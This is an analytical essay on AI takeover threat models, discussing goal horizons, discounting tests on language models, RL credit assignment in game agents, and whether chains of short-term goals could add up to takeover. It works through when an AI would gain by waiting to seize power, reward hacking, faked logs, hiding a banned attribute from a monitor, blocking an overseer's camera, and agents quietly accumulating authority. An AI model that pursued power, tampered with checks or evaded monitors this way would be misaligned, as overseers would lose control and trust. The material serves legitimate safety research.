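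Whether an AI should wait depends on how quickly its prospects improve. With an average service life of six months, its chance of still being in service halves about every 4.2 months, so waiting improves its overall chance only while an attempt's chance of success doubles faster than that. Suppose an attempt has a 5% chance of success today. If that chance doubles every three months, it reaches 20% after six months. The AI has a 37% chance of lasting that long, so its overall chance is 7.4% and it should wait. If the chance of success takes six months to double, the overall chance from waiting six months is 3.7%, which is lower than today's 5%, so it should not wait.

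This makes acting now better than acting later, but never acting may still be the best option. If the chance of success is 5%, power in the earlier comparison must be worth 39 after discounting, up from 19. An AI with such poor odds might prefer to do its job, or to bargain openly with people for some of what it wants.

However, an AI that expects its developer to retire it soon also has less to lose. If the value of its ordinary work and the loss from failure both fell to a tenth, power would have to be worth only 3.9. The argument for early attempts is therefore strongest for an AI that expects to lose its goal whatever it does, and much weaker for one that expects its successors to want similar things.

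An AI might also accept a slight change to its goal in return for much better odds of success. After many such changes, each of which seemed acceptable at the time, it could end up pursuing a goal it would originally have opposed. An AI only just capable of takeover may judge these trade-offs badly, so some systems might act too early and others wait too long. Early attempts would fail more often than late ones, and each failure that people noticed would warn them.

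### Why might a goal outlast the training episode?

Training directly teaches a model to care about results only within an episode, the period over which training rewards or penalises the model's behaviour. Carlsmith points out that if training runs from January to July, it can't penalise a model for ignoring what happens more than six months ahead. A model that cared only about results within the episode would attempt a takeover only if it could finish and benefit before the episode ended. A model would therefore attempt a 90-day takeover only if its episodes were very long or its goal extended beyond them.

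One reason to expect long-term goals is that a goal may have no time limit by default. Suppose a developer trains a model to collect gold coins in ten-minute games. A model whose goal is to get coins at any time can earn as much reward as one whose goal is to get them only in the next ten minutes, provided it never gets a chance to give up coins now for more later. Similarly, a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem may still have the goal of somebody solving it after the time is up.

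The model may also measure time in actions rather than minutes. It might learn to finish a job within 100 clicks, which could take a minute in training but a month in an office where it has to wait for replies. Carlsmith thinks this makes goals that outlast the episode somewhat more likely, because a limit on clicks may not limit calendar time.

Longer episodes might encourage such goals too. A model trained on month-long projects practices predicting distant consequences and taking them into account, and it could apply the same habits to a goal that extends further. Carlsmith also suspects that a model trained to care about the next year is more likely to end up caring about the indefinite future than one trained to care about the next five minutes, though he admits he can't justify this.

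Developers may also create long-term goals on purpose. They can't easily train a model on many year-long attempts to run a company, so they might reward it for decisions that look likely to raise profits in a year's time. This could teach the model to care about distant profits, or just to please its judges. Because the judges can't see the long-term results, they might also reinforce a long-term goal they didn't intend.

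The main counterargument is that training penalises a long-term goal whenever it reduces reward within the episode. A model that spent its five minutes writing an appeal to future mathematicians would get a low score, even if the appeal made a solution more likely in the end. This pressure exists in month-long episodes as well as five-minute ones. Developers can add to it by offering a model the choice between coins now and more coins later, then penalising it for waiting. But the method works best before the model understands that it is in training, because a model that did understand might take the coins now to protect its long-term goal.

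It also isn't always obvious where an episode ends. Carlsmith describes a 2020 test by Krueger and colleagues in which an agent could take one point for itself or give ten points to the next day's agent. Simple agents trained with one common method learned to take the point. Those trained with another, Q-learning, sometimes learned to give the points away about 90% of the time, even though the training was set to ignore rewards on later days. A reader of Carlsmith objected that his definition of an episode rules out direct pressure towards longer-term goals, when such pressure may only be rare.

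An AI's goal can also extend beyond its training episode without reaching far enough into the future to motivate takeover. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a model trained on ten-minute episodes cares about gold coins over the next six months but can't escape for at least a year, so it has no reason to plan an escape. He warns that many alignment researchers are longtermists, people who give great weight to the distant future, and may too readily assume that an AI would be one too.

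Carlsmith nevertheless estimated about a 25% chance that ordinary training on long, varied tasks would produce a model that performs well partly to gain power later. This estimate assumes that the model pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than people.

### How patient are language models?

Economists often measure patience by offering people a choice between money now and more money later. *EconEvals* (2025) reports the same kind of test on 16 language models. Each model chose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum after a delay of one month to five years. The models' choices implied annual interest rates of 3.8% to 11.4%, and newer models generally chose more consistently. Even at 11.4%, a payoff keeps 97% of its value when delayed by 90 days and half its value when delayed by about six years. If AI systems were this patient about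 power, the delay would barely deter them from a 90-day plan.

In a different test, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found that language models' discount rates were one-eighth to one-third of people's. It used a hyperbolic formula, which divides the value of a reward *t* days away by 1 + *kt*. People's *k* was about 0.013, so a payoff in 90 days keeps about 46% of its value for them, compared with 72–87% for the models. Over a year, however, the models' rates are equivalent to roughly 60–160% interest, many times the rates in *EconEvals*. The two tests used different models and questions, but such a large gap suggests that a model's patience depends heavily on how one measures it.

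The shape of the discount matters as well as its size. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that a hyperbolic curve closely fits GPT-4o's choices, and that such curves fit larger models better. An agent with a hyperbolic discount can change its mind as a reward gets closer. With *k* at 0.013, it would choose 15 points over getting 10 points 60 days sooner if both were at least a year away, but would take the 10 points once they were available immediately. An AI like this might decide to wait for power but later settle for a smaller reward that comes sooner.

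Other experiments found less stable preferences. Most models in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) showed no orderly pattern of discounting. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that two reasoning models chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. Rios-Sialer and colleagues altered a small model's internal activity and raised its odds of choosing a long-term answer over a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4. Developers might eventually be able to set a model's patience deliberately.

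Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models could choose the option that fits a deadline. They offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, when only results within one to five years counted. The small model chose the ten-year option about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. Of 30 models, only leading ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models chose correctly at least 95% of the time. An AI that can't do this might start a takeover whose benefits would come too late for its goal, or miss one whose benefits would come in time.

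None of these experiments offered a model power for itself. A model that chooses $110 next year over $100 today may be giving its user sensible financial advice. In *EconEvals*, most models followed an interest rate almost perfectly when the user specified one, so their default rate may reveal little about any goal of their own.

Some evidence also suggests that simple choice tests are poor guides to behaviour. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave three models standard tests of how much they valued their own gains, other players' gains, equality and the environment. The results did not consistently predict what the models did in games where these aims conflicted, and behaviour in one game predicted behaviour in another better than the tests did.

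Abels and colleagues allowed for impatience when they analysed the games, although the tests did not measure patience. A player who contributes little to a shared fund might not care about the others, might discount the later benefits, or might fail to think ahead. Similarly, a model that passes up an early chance to gain power might be waiting for a better one, might not have detected the chance, or might not be seeking power at all.

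## Can training on short-term rewards produce long-range strategy?

Companies train AI systems mostly on short tasks with quick feedback. If such training could teach only short-range skills, an AI would need practice on projects lasting months or years before it could attempt a takeover. Game-playing agents provide the clearest evidence on whether training has this limit, because their developers choose exactly what to reward and how heavily to discount later rewards.

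### How a distant reward affects a present choice

Most game-playing agents learn a *value function*, an estimate of how much reward will follow from each position. *Temporal-difference learning* trains this estimate without waiting for the game to end. After each move, the agent moves its estimate for the previous position towards the reward it received plus its discounted estimate for the new position.

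For example, an agent might play a game in which it moves from A to B to C and then wins. Winning is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and every estimate starts at zero.

| After game | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

With each game, the win affects the estimate for a position one move earlier. Real agents change their estimates by only a fraction each time, so they need many more games.

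Suppose the agent can also take a prize of 0.5 at A, which ends the game. The prize looks better while B is worth nothing. Once B is worth 0.9, moving on is worth 0.81, so the agent gives up the prize for a win three moves away. It only has to look one move ahead, because the value of B already reflects what comes later. With a discount factor of 0.7, moving on would be worth 0.49 and the agent would take the prize.

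The method works over much longer periods. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Berner, Brockman and colleagues trained a network to predict the winner of a 45-minute video game from 30-second segments. Only the last segment of each game contained the result, so for every other segment they used the network's own prediction at its end as the correct answer. Information about the result therefore moved back through the game 30 seconds at a time, and the predictions kept improving during training.

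### OpenAI Five

The network was part of OpenAI Five, an AI system that plays Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI Five acts 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times a game, compared with about 80 moves in a typical chess game. It learned by playing against itself. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0, then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

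OpenAI (2018) raised the discount factor, γ, from 0.998 to 0.9997 during training. A reward *n* actions away has a weight of γⁿ, so the weight halves every 346 actions (46 seconds) at 0.998 and every 2,310 actions (about five minutes) at 0.9997. Berner and colleagues instead report the length of a step divided by 1 − γ, which is about 1.44 times the half-life. The table converts their later settings.

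| Version | Half-life of a reward | Weight of a win 45 minutes away |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.998 | 46 seconds | About 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| γ = 0.9997 | 5 minutes | 0.2% |
| Final version, 2019 | 10 minutes | 4% |
| "Rerun", retrained from scratch in 2019 | 2 minutes, later 4 | 0.06% at the later setting |

Rerun beat the final version of OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games, even though at the start of a long game Rerun gave almost no weight to winning. An agent can therefore play a 45-minute game well while giving weight mostly to the next few minutes.

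A longer horizon still helped. Berner and colleagues continued training a skilled agent, which had a half-life of about two minutes, using various half-lives. Longer half-lives led to more wins against the original agent, with diminishing returns, up to the longest they tried (about four to eight minutes).

OpenAI Five also learned to make sacrifices. It repeatedly gave up its own "safe lane", the part of the map a team can most easily defend, to take control of the enemy's. Professional players had adopted this strategy only in the previous few years, and one commentator said it took him eight years to learn. The agent also passed up gold to gain control of the map, which OpenAI took as evidence that it was "truly optimizing over a long horizon". OpenAI later wrote that the fundamental improvement it needed was scale, although its researchers had expected long horizons to require new methods,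 such as *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, which splits a task into levels.

People supplied some of the long-range strategy, however. OpenAI's researchers wrote the rules for which items each character should buy during a game. They also used *shaped rewards*, extra rewards for things that usually lead to a win. Winning earned 5 points, but destroying one of the enemy's outer towers earned 2.25, and gold, experience and health earned points too. The researchers shrank every reward except the one for winning as the game went on. Even so, if a reward's value halved with every five minutes of delay, then ten minutes into a 45-minute game, a tower that the team could destroy within a minute was worth about 1.1 points and the eventual win about 0.04. Rewards for the next few towers may therefore have been enough to teach the system to give up gold for control of the map.

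To see how much the shaped rewards mattered, Berner and colleagues trained a smaller agent that earned points only for winning or losing, with a reward half-life of about 40 minutes. It reached a skill rating of 155, compared with 100 for a program with hand-written rules and 254 for the version that beat the champions. That version trained on a much larger scale, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but the smaller agent also learned much more slowly than a similar one with shaped rewards. The smaller agent coordinated fights well near the end of the game and played less well at the start, as one would expect if it learned what wins by working backwards from the end.

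In an earlier test of the one-on-one game, rewarding only wins and losses made training about ten times slower and produced a weaker player. Shaped rewards therefore helped a great deal, though an agent could learn some long-range strategy without them.

### When is a reward at the end enough?

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess without intermediate rewards. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. They trained its value function directly on the final result of each game, rather than on its value estimate for the next position.

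AlphaZero also searches ahead before it moves. In training it ran 800 simulations per move, using the value function to judge the positions where they stopped. It later played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 28 and drawing the rest. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second in these games, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, which shows that judging positions well enough can replace a great deal of looking ahead.

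AlphaZero could learn from the final result alone because it played against itself. A player that faces itself wins about as often as it loses, however badly it plays, so even its early games included wins to learn from. It also had perfect knowledge of the rules and could play 44 million games in nine hours.

An agent without an equal opponent may never succeed by chance. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), Baker, Akkaya and colleagues trained an agent to make a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build tools. This usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. Collecting even one log takes 60 attacks in a row on the same tree, which an agent choosing actions at random would almost never do.

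The researchers therefore rewarded the agent for each item on the way to the pickaxe. Even then, an agent with no prior training earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. Before training on the rewards, the successful agent learned to imitate people playing in about 70,000 hours of online videos, then in a smaller set of videos about the early game. It made the pickaxe in 2.5% of its ten-minute games, compared with 12% for people given the same goal.

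The agent also had to keep skills it couldn't use yet. Without a penalty for drifting from what it had learned from the videos, it got no further than logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. Baker and colleagues think it forgot the later skills while learning the earlier ones. Most of the agent's long-range strategy came from people, who supplied the list of items and the videos to imitate.

### Adding rewards without changing the goal

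Rewarding progress can teach an agent the wrong behavior. In one experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle got a reward for moving towards its destination and no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed how to avoid this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every position *s* a score Φ(*s*), called its *potential*. When the agent moves from *s* to a new position *s*′, it gets an extra reward of

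γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Adding this reward leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever scores the designer chose. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.) The reason is that the extra rewards cancel over a whole game. Discounted back to the start, the first two add up to

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] = γ²Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₀)

The score of the middle position cancels out, and the same happens at every later step. If the end of the game has a score of zero, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains, which is the same whatever the agent does. In each circle, the cyclist would lose as much by riding away from the goal as it gained by riding toward it. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task.

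The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but the agent will find it sooner only if the scores are informative. In the earlier three-position game, suppose the designer sets the scores to the true values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Moving from A to B then earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, while taking the prize earns 0.5 − 0.81 = −0.31. The agent now makes the right choice even if it cares only about its next reward. But the designer had to solve the whole game to work out the scores. A rough guide, such as the distance to the destination, requires less knowledge but helps the agent less.

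OpenAI Five's rewards only loosely resembled potentials, and Berner and colleagues say the guarantee does not apply to these rewards. For example, the agent kept its reward for collecting gold even after losing the gold. The rewards worked because the team knew Dota 2 well enough to reward things that usually lead to a win.

No company would knowingly reward an AI for progress toward takeover, but one that rewarded it for gaining money, computing power or people's trust in ordinary business tasks would be teaching it to recognise positions that are also useful for gaining power.

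### Does this carry over to language models?

Language models resemble the Minecraft agent more than AlphaZero, since they first learn to imitate people and then train on rewards. Many of those rewards depend only on whether the final answer is right. It is still unclear whether practice on short tasks prepares a model for longer ones.

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested this in *h1* by joining school maths problems into chains, with each answer used as an input to the next problem. They trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, and rewarded it only for the final answer. The table shows how often the model solved chains of different lengths.

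| Training | 1 problem | 3 problems | 5 problems | 8 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 83% | 20% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Single problems only | 87% | 21% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Chains of five only | 83% | 20% | 1.5% | 0% |
| One problem, then chains up to four | 85% | 40% | 9.2% | 1.7% |
| One problem, then chains up to five | 86% | 36% | 9.8% | 2.2% |

Training on single problems hardly improved the model's performance on chains of problems. The model solved 83% of single problems, so it would have solved 57% of three-problem chains if its errors had been independent, but it solved only 20%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that solving chains takes separate skills, such as keeping track of earlier results.

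Training on somewhat shorter chains helped a lot. A model that had never trained on chains of five solved 9.2% of them, nearly as many as one that had. The benefit shrank as the chains got longer, and both models still failed about 98% of chains of eight. The training also raised the model's score on a much harder maths competition from 5% to 10.5%, but slightly lowered its scores on geometry problems.

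Training only on chains of five didn't work because the model almost never got a whole chain right. When a model is rewarded only for complete success, how much it can learn from a batch of attempts depends on how many succeed. In a simplified mathematical model, Motwani and colleagues show that the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with task length if training starts at full length, but much more slowly if the tasks get longer in stages.

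Rewards for partial progress can have the same effect. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) found that a model made no progress on extremely hard maths problems when rewarded only for the final answer, but improved when rewarded for each segment of the solution. As with potentials, poorly designed rewards of this kind can lead to worse policies. The method also needs a worked solution to every problem, so someone must already know a way to reach the goal.

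The results for agents, which have to act as well as answer, are mixed:

- *SERO* (2026) added a new training method to an existing one on simulated household chores. In settings from the training data, success rose from 90% to 99% on plans of up to five steps but stayed at 90% on plans of seven or more. In new settings, success on the long plans rose from 84% to 87%, which is less than the margin of error for the original method.
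- *T1* (2026) trained an agent to work through a computer's command line. Its score on a benchmark of long tasks rose from 18.9 to 23.6 after it learned from examples, then to 27.9 after reinforcement learning. The experiment didn't separate the effect of rewarding partial progress from other changes to the training.
- *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that standard training on coding tasks gave little benefit on unfamiliar tasks with long inputs, and sometimes made models worse at them. A modified method did better.

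These experiments suggest that skills can carry over to tasks only slightly longer than those in training, and not automatically. They are weak evidence about the best models, because most used small models and some "long" tasks had only seven steps. The best models' time horizons have grown rapidly, but this doesn't settle the question, because the growth could have come from longer training tasks rather than better generalisation.

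### Why long training tasks are scarce

*Beyond The Last Horizon*, a 2025 essay from the AI Futures Project, argues that AI systems struggle with long tasks because they get little practice at them. An AI can't practice starting a company or fighting a war a billion times a day. Even a billion ten-hour video games would take ten billion hours of play. People learn from far fewer examples, and evolution has already prepared them for long pursuits such as finding a mate.

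During training, OpenAI Five played 180 years' worth of Dota 2 a day, which is about two million 45-minute games. The same amount of experience would cover only 180 one-year projects. If those projects involved real customers or factories, each would also take a full year to produce its result, however many ran at once.

The essay also gives a reason to expect faster progress. People carry out twenty-year projects using general skills, such as organising work, learning new things and regrouping after a failure, rather than a separate skill for long projects. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, built Facebook one stage at a time, writing the website, then raising money, then hiring people, with at most a vague idea of where it would lead. An AI that acquired these general skills might go from one-year projects to much longer ones more easily than it had gone from seconds to days.

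The results from *h1* fit part of this argument, since training on short chains taught the model something about longer ones. But keeping track of five sums is much simpler than running a company. The argument is more convincing for projects that give useful feedback at every stage than for those where an early mistake stays hidden for years.

A takeover is an extreme case because an AI can't practise the whole thing even once, so it can't learn from being rewarded for success. It would have to combine skills learned from other long projects, such as running businesses, defending computer networks and negotiating. Companies have strong commercial reasons to train AI systems in all of these skills.

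### Long-range skill without long-range motive

An agent can be good at long projects without caring about anything far in the future. Rerun, with its half-life of about four minutes, resembled the labourer in the house-building example, who does lasting work to get paid on Friday.

An AI system can also predict events that are too distant to carry much weight in its decisions. In the first game against the world champions, OpenAI Five killed three opponents in a row after about 18 minutes and then predicted a 95% chance of winning. The game lasted another 20 minutes, and with a ten-minute half-life on rewards, a win that far off had only about a quarter of its full weight. The agent could still predict the win because OpenAI had trained the prediction separately from the rewards.

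Training a model on short-term rewards is poor evidence that it can't plan far ahead. Even if it can, that skill is poor evidence that it has long-term goals. A language model that completes a month-long project may be pursuing the project's result, the approval of whoever judges it, or only the completion of the next subtask.

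## Could a chain of short-term goals replace one long-term goal?

AI systems that each cared only about their current task might carry out a takeover that took years, just as labourers who think only about Friday's wages can build a house that takes two years. Every agent in the chain would pursue a short-term goal, and none would want or plan the final outcome, but the chain would still end with AI systems in lasting control against human wishes. If this can happen, showing that every AI system has a short goal horizon would not rule out a takeover.

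A chain of short-term goals leads to a takeover only if AI systems take power or refuse to give it back at some point in the chain. Otherwise the result is gradual disempowerment.

### Three conditions

A chain of this kind works only if:

1. each link pays off soon enough for the agent that carries it out;
2. each link leaves something the next agent can build on;
3. something keeps the links pointing in the same direction.

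A building site meets all three conditions because the labourers get paid every week, the walls stay up overnight, and everyone works from the same drawings.

If a company deletes an AI agent's files and withdraws its permissions after each job, the next agent starts from scratch, however much power the last one gathered. For a chain of short-term goals to add up to a takeover, the gains have to persist somewhere, such as in shared memory, in permissions that nobody withdraws, or in people's habit of trusting AI.

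Direction matters because steps in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose each of 10,000 jobs moves the power of AI systems up or down by one unit. If both are equally likely, the total will typically end within about 100 units of where it started. If 60% of the jobs move it up, it will rise by about 2,000 units. Even 51% would give a rise of about 200, so a slight but persistent bias is enough if the chain is long.

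### What could keep the direction constant?

A chain of short-term goals might replace one long-term goal because power helps with almost any goal. An agent that books travel and an agent that runs a laboratory would both do better with more money, computing power and access. If each agent acquires a little more of these than it had and leaves them in place, later agents start with the extra resources, even though they have different goals.

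This bias is weaker for agents with little time. An agent with an hour to finish a job might spend ten minutes getting access that saves it half an hour, but it wouldn't spend fifty minutes. It also has no reason to preserve its gains for the next agent or to protect other agents. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes "fitness-seekers", AI systems that mainly want to do well in training and evaluations. One that cared only about its own reward would readily report another AI's misbehaviour for a reward.

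Selection could also keep a chain of short-term goals heading in the same direction. Companies keep and copy the agents that get the best results, so if gathering resources improves results, agents that do so will become more common, whether or not anyone wants that. An organisation can keep to one direction in a similar way. The East India Company traded for more than 150 years before it seized Bengal, so its founders can't have been working towards that, but each generation passed its ships, soldiers and appetite for trade to the next. However, selection favours only what has already worked, and people can drop an agent if they notice it gathering too much power.

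The most reliable way to keep a chain of short tasks directed at a long-term goal is for a person to hold the goal and assign the tasks. If that person wants to seize a country, the result is a human coup rather than an AI takeover. For AI systems to end up in control, the person would have to unknowingly steer towards that outcome, for example by pursuing growth in a way that always gives AI more authority.

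Another AI could hold the long-term goal instead. Redwood Research warns that hostile people or AI systems could recruit fitness-seekers with small rewards, because so little satisfies them. It also points out that an ambitious goal might need to arise in only one copy of an AI before spreading to others through shared memory. Both cases still involve a long-term goal, but far fewer agents have to start with one.

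### The case that short-term AI is enough

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022) argued in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that AI systems with short-term goals will do most of the useful work. They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, such as a piece of software or a bridge design. Running a company or a country is a long-term goal, because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until its results are known.

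Barak and Edelman accept that AI will far surpass people in many fields, and they assume for the sake of argument that somebody could build a capable AI with long-term goals. But that AI would have to beat people helped by powerful AI with short-term goals, and Barak and Edelman doubt it would have much of an advantage over them.

Barak and Edelman's main reason is that planning skill brings diminishing returns as the horizon gets longer. An elaborate weather model predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a simple one, but for a day several months away neither does much better than the seasonal average. They think business and politics are similarly chaotic. They also cite the Swedish army's entrance tests, in which future chief executives and politicians scored lower than people who went into professions such as medicine.

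The test scores are weak evidence. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, replied that chief executives are still fairly clever, that experience matters a lot in their job, and that companies don't always choose the best person. Another commenter objected that some long-range effects are easy to predict, since more resources and better technology will nearly always be useful later. Barak and Edelman themselves mention that in chess, teams of a human and a program used to beat programs playing alone, but that the human would now probably add nothing.

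If long-range planning brings little advantage, an AI loses little by doing without it, which makes a chain of short-term goals more plausible. Barak and Edelman don't draw this conclusion, because they hold that short-term systems by design can't have a goal such as taking over the world. Their example is GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word. If its goal were to make as many correct predictions as possible over a long text, it could write "blah" again and again. The first few would be poor predictions, but after that each "blah" would be almost certain to follow the last. GPT-3 doesn't do this, because training scored each prediction separately.

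Barak and Edelman dismiss a similar worry about an AI that writes both software and the tests for it. Such an AI could write a faulty test, accept a low score for it, and earn high scores later because its software would pass the test easily. They argue that the AI won't do this as long as training rewards each task separately.

### Would short-term systems stay short-term?

Christiano's main reply was that companies would have trouble keeping the rewards separate and short-term. A company that wants an AI to write good code can read the code and ask the AI to explain it, or it can run the code and see what users say in the first hour. Running the code is a better test, particularly if the AI is a better programmer than its judges. But basing rewards on that test also rewards the AI for hiding complaints or faking the logs during that hour.

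If the company discovers the tampering a week later, it may be tempted to mark those cases as failures and train on them. The AI might then learn not to tamper, or only to avoid tampering that people would catch within a week. In the second case, the company's attempt to fix a short-term problem has given the AI a longer-term goal. If each round of retraining doubled the period over which the AI had to avoid being caught, thirteen rounds would extend that period from one hour to almost a year. Christiano's "wild" guess in 2022 was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same methods.

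Retraining might also just change which systems survive. Christiano imagines that 5% of AI systems have long-term goals and the other 95% tamper whenever doing so brings a quick benefit. If each round of checks removed half of the short-term systems and none of the long-term ones, the long-term share would rise from 5% to 63% after five rounds. Honest systems would survive every round too, so the result depends partly on how common they were at the start.

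Ajeya Cotra made a related argument in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), a few months before Barak and Edelman's essay. A fictional company, Magma, trains an AI called Alex to get as much reward as possible. As Alex becomes more powerful, the surest way to get the maximum reward is to seize control of whatever determines it, such as the data centre that records it. If Magma catches and punishes an early attempt, Alex has a reason to avoid anything people might punish later, but it still has a reason to attempt a coup that succeeds before anyone can respond, since nobody could then lower its reward. Cotra therefore expects that punishing warning signs would "likely select for patience".

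Cotra later added that a reward isn't final if people go back and correct it. A score given after ten minutes might change months later, and a model trained on corrected scores has reason to care about the final one. The model could then care about what happens over a period much longer than the task.

Edelman doubted that companies would let this happen, because unless an AI hid its tampering extremely well, some of the damage would reach the company's profits and alarm its managers. Christiano answered that a problem common enough to hurt profits is also easy to train away, and that he was worried companies would respond in that way. His earlier scenario, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), describes a society that handles AI more competently than he expects but has a worse outcome than he expects.

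Barak proposed instead to divide the work among AI systems with separate goals that people can measure, such as one that writes code and another that looks for bugs. Christiano liked this approach but compared it to laypeople supervising Amazon's senior engineers, if those engineers cared only about looking good that day. The laypeople could let the engineers criticise one another's work but would struggle to tell who was right.

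Christiano and Cotra give good reasons to doubt that short-term systems are safe by design. But they don't show that a chain of short-term goals can replace a long-term one, because in their stories training gradually produces an AI with a longer goal horizon, and that AI takes over.

### How much can a short-term AI do for someone with a long-term goal?

Carlsmith considers a person who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI suggests one step at a time and cares only about whether the person approves of each suggestion. If the person can recognise good steps but not invent them, the AI's best way to win approval is to suggest steps that lead to a billion dollars. Carlsmith says one might think of such an AI as a series of separate agents, each with a very short goal horizon.

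He thinks much of the research needed to make AI safe could work this way. Short-term systems could write papers for people to review, run brief experiments, look for bugs and test security. A superhuman result over a long period doesn't necessarily require a superhuman AI that wants that result.

The billion-dollar example meets all three conditions for a chain, because the person supplies the direction. In a takeover that nobody wants, there is no judge who recognises good steps towards takeover and rewards them. A judge's mistakes wouldn't supply that direction either. Carlsmith points out that if the AI learned to win approval for bad plans, the person would get plans that look good but don't work, not plans designed to put AI in control.

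Carlsmith has four remaining worries. Some tasks might be too hard for people to check. Developers might fail to produce AI systems that care only about the short term. Someone could fairly easily turn such a system into a dangerous one with long-term goals. And systems trained directly on long-term goals might simply work better. He thinks people may well build systems with long-term goals anyway, partly because they want AI to care about distant harm. For example, a company wants its model to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years.

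### Training one step at a time

Researchers at Google DeepMind turned a similar idea into a training method. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, wanted to prevent multi-step *reward hacking*, in which an agent carries out several steps that together earn a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The two methods reward an action differently:

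ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later

Under ordinary training, an action that sets up a later hack is reinforced by the reward for the hack. Under MONA, the action gets no extra reward unless the overseer thinks it is a good idea. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current reward and the overseer's approval, but none to influence later states or rewards.

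They tested the method in three settings.

| Setting | The hack | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model writes tests, then code that must pass them | Write correct but very easy tests | Learned the hack, and its code did badly on better tests | Scored lower on its own tests but wrote better code |
| A language model summarises a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides | Hide the nationality in the summary | Learned the hack | Did about as well as possible without using nationality |
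| An agent pushes a box into a hole, watched by a camera that ends the game | Block the camera with one box, then push both in | Learned the hack | Pushed in one box |

The first setting closely resembles the case Barak and Edelman dismissed. They were right that an AI rewarded separately for each task wouldn't sabotage its own tests, but ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards the whole sequence, taught the model to do it.

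In the loan setting, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the ordinary model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English teacher with suspicion. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary model's decisions became much worse, while the MONA model's stayed about the same.

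The box game shows most clearly why a one-step agent won't make a preparation that lowers its immediate reward. Each move loses 0.01 points and each box in the hole earns 1. Suppose the honest route puts one box in the hole in 10 moves, and the hack puts in two in 30 moves. The honest route earns 0.90 and the hack 1.70, so an agent that counts the whole game will block the camera. But blocking the camera earns nothing by itself and the overseer doesn't approve of it, so the MONA agent heads for the hole. When Farquhar and colleagues let agents optimise over more moves, the hack became more common.

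The approval also has to come from a prediction rather than the result. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made after reading each summary. The hack came back because the first model learned to write summaries that influenced the copy.

An agent trained with MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than one trained the ordinary way, and it can't learn a brilliant strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which baffled experts at the time but turned out to be excellent. MONA also doesn't stop hacks that take a single step, and it can't guarantee that a model has no long-term goals from some other source. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because monitoring was probably enough for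 those. The experiments were also small, since both language-model settings had only two steps.

MONA agents can still take part in long projects, but only in a direction their overseer approves of. This is some evidence that short-term agents can do long-range work for someone else, but that they won't make the preparations a long plan needs if left on their own.

### Steps that cost something now

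Whether a chain of short-term goals can work without a patient agent depends on when its losses and gains occur. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to buy its supplies and replaces the agent every quarter. Each agent cares only about the savings it makes in its own quarter. The table shows two ways to gain authority, with invented numbers measured in points of savings.

| | Persuade managers to delegate more | Replace a system that staff control |
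|---|---|---|
| Cost this quarter | 2 | 5 |
| Gain this quarter | 5 | 0 |
| Gain in each later quarter | 5 | 4 |
| Value to an agent that counts one quarter | +3 | −5 |
| Value to an agent that counts three quarters | +13 | +3 |

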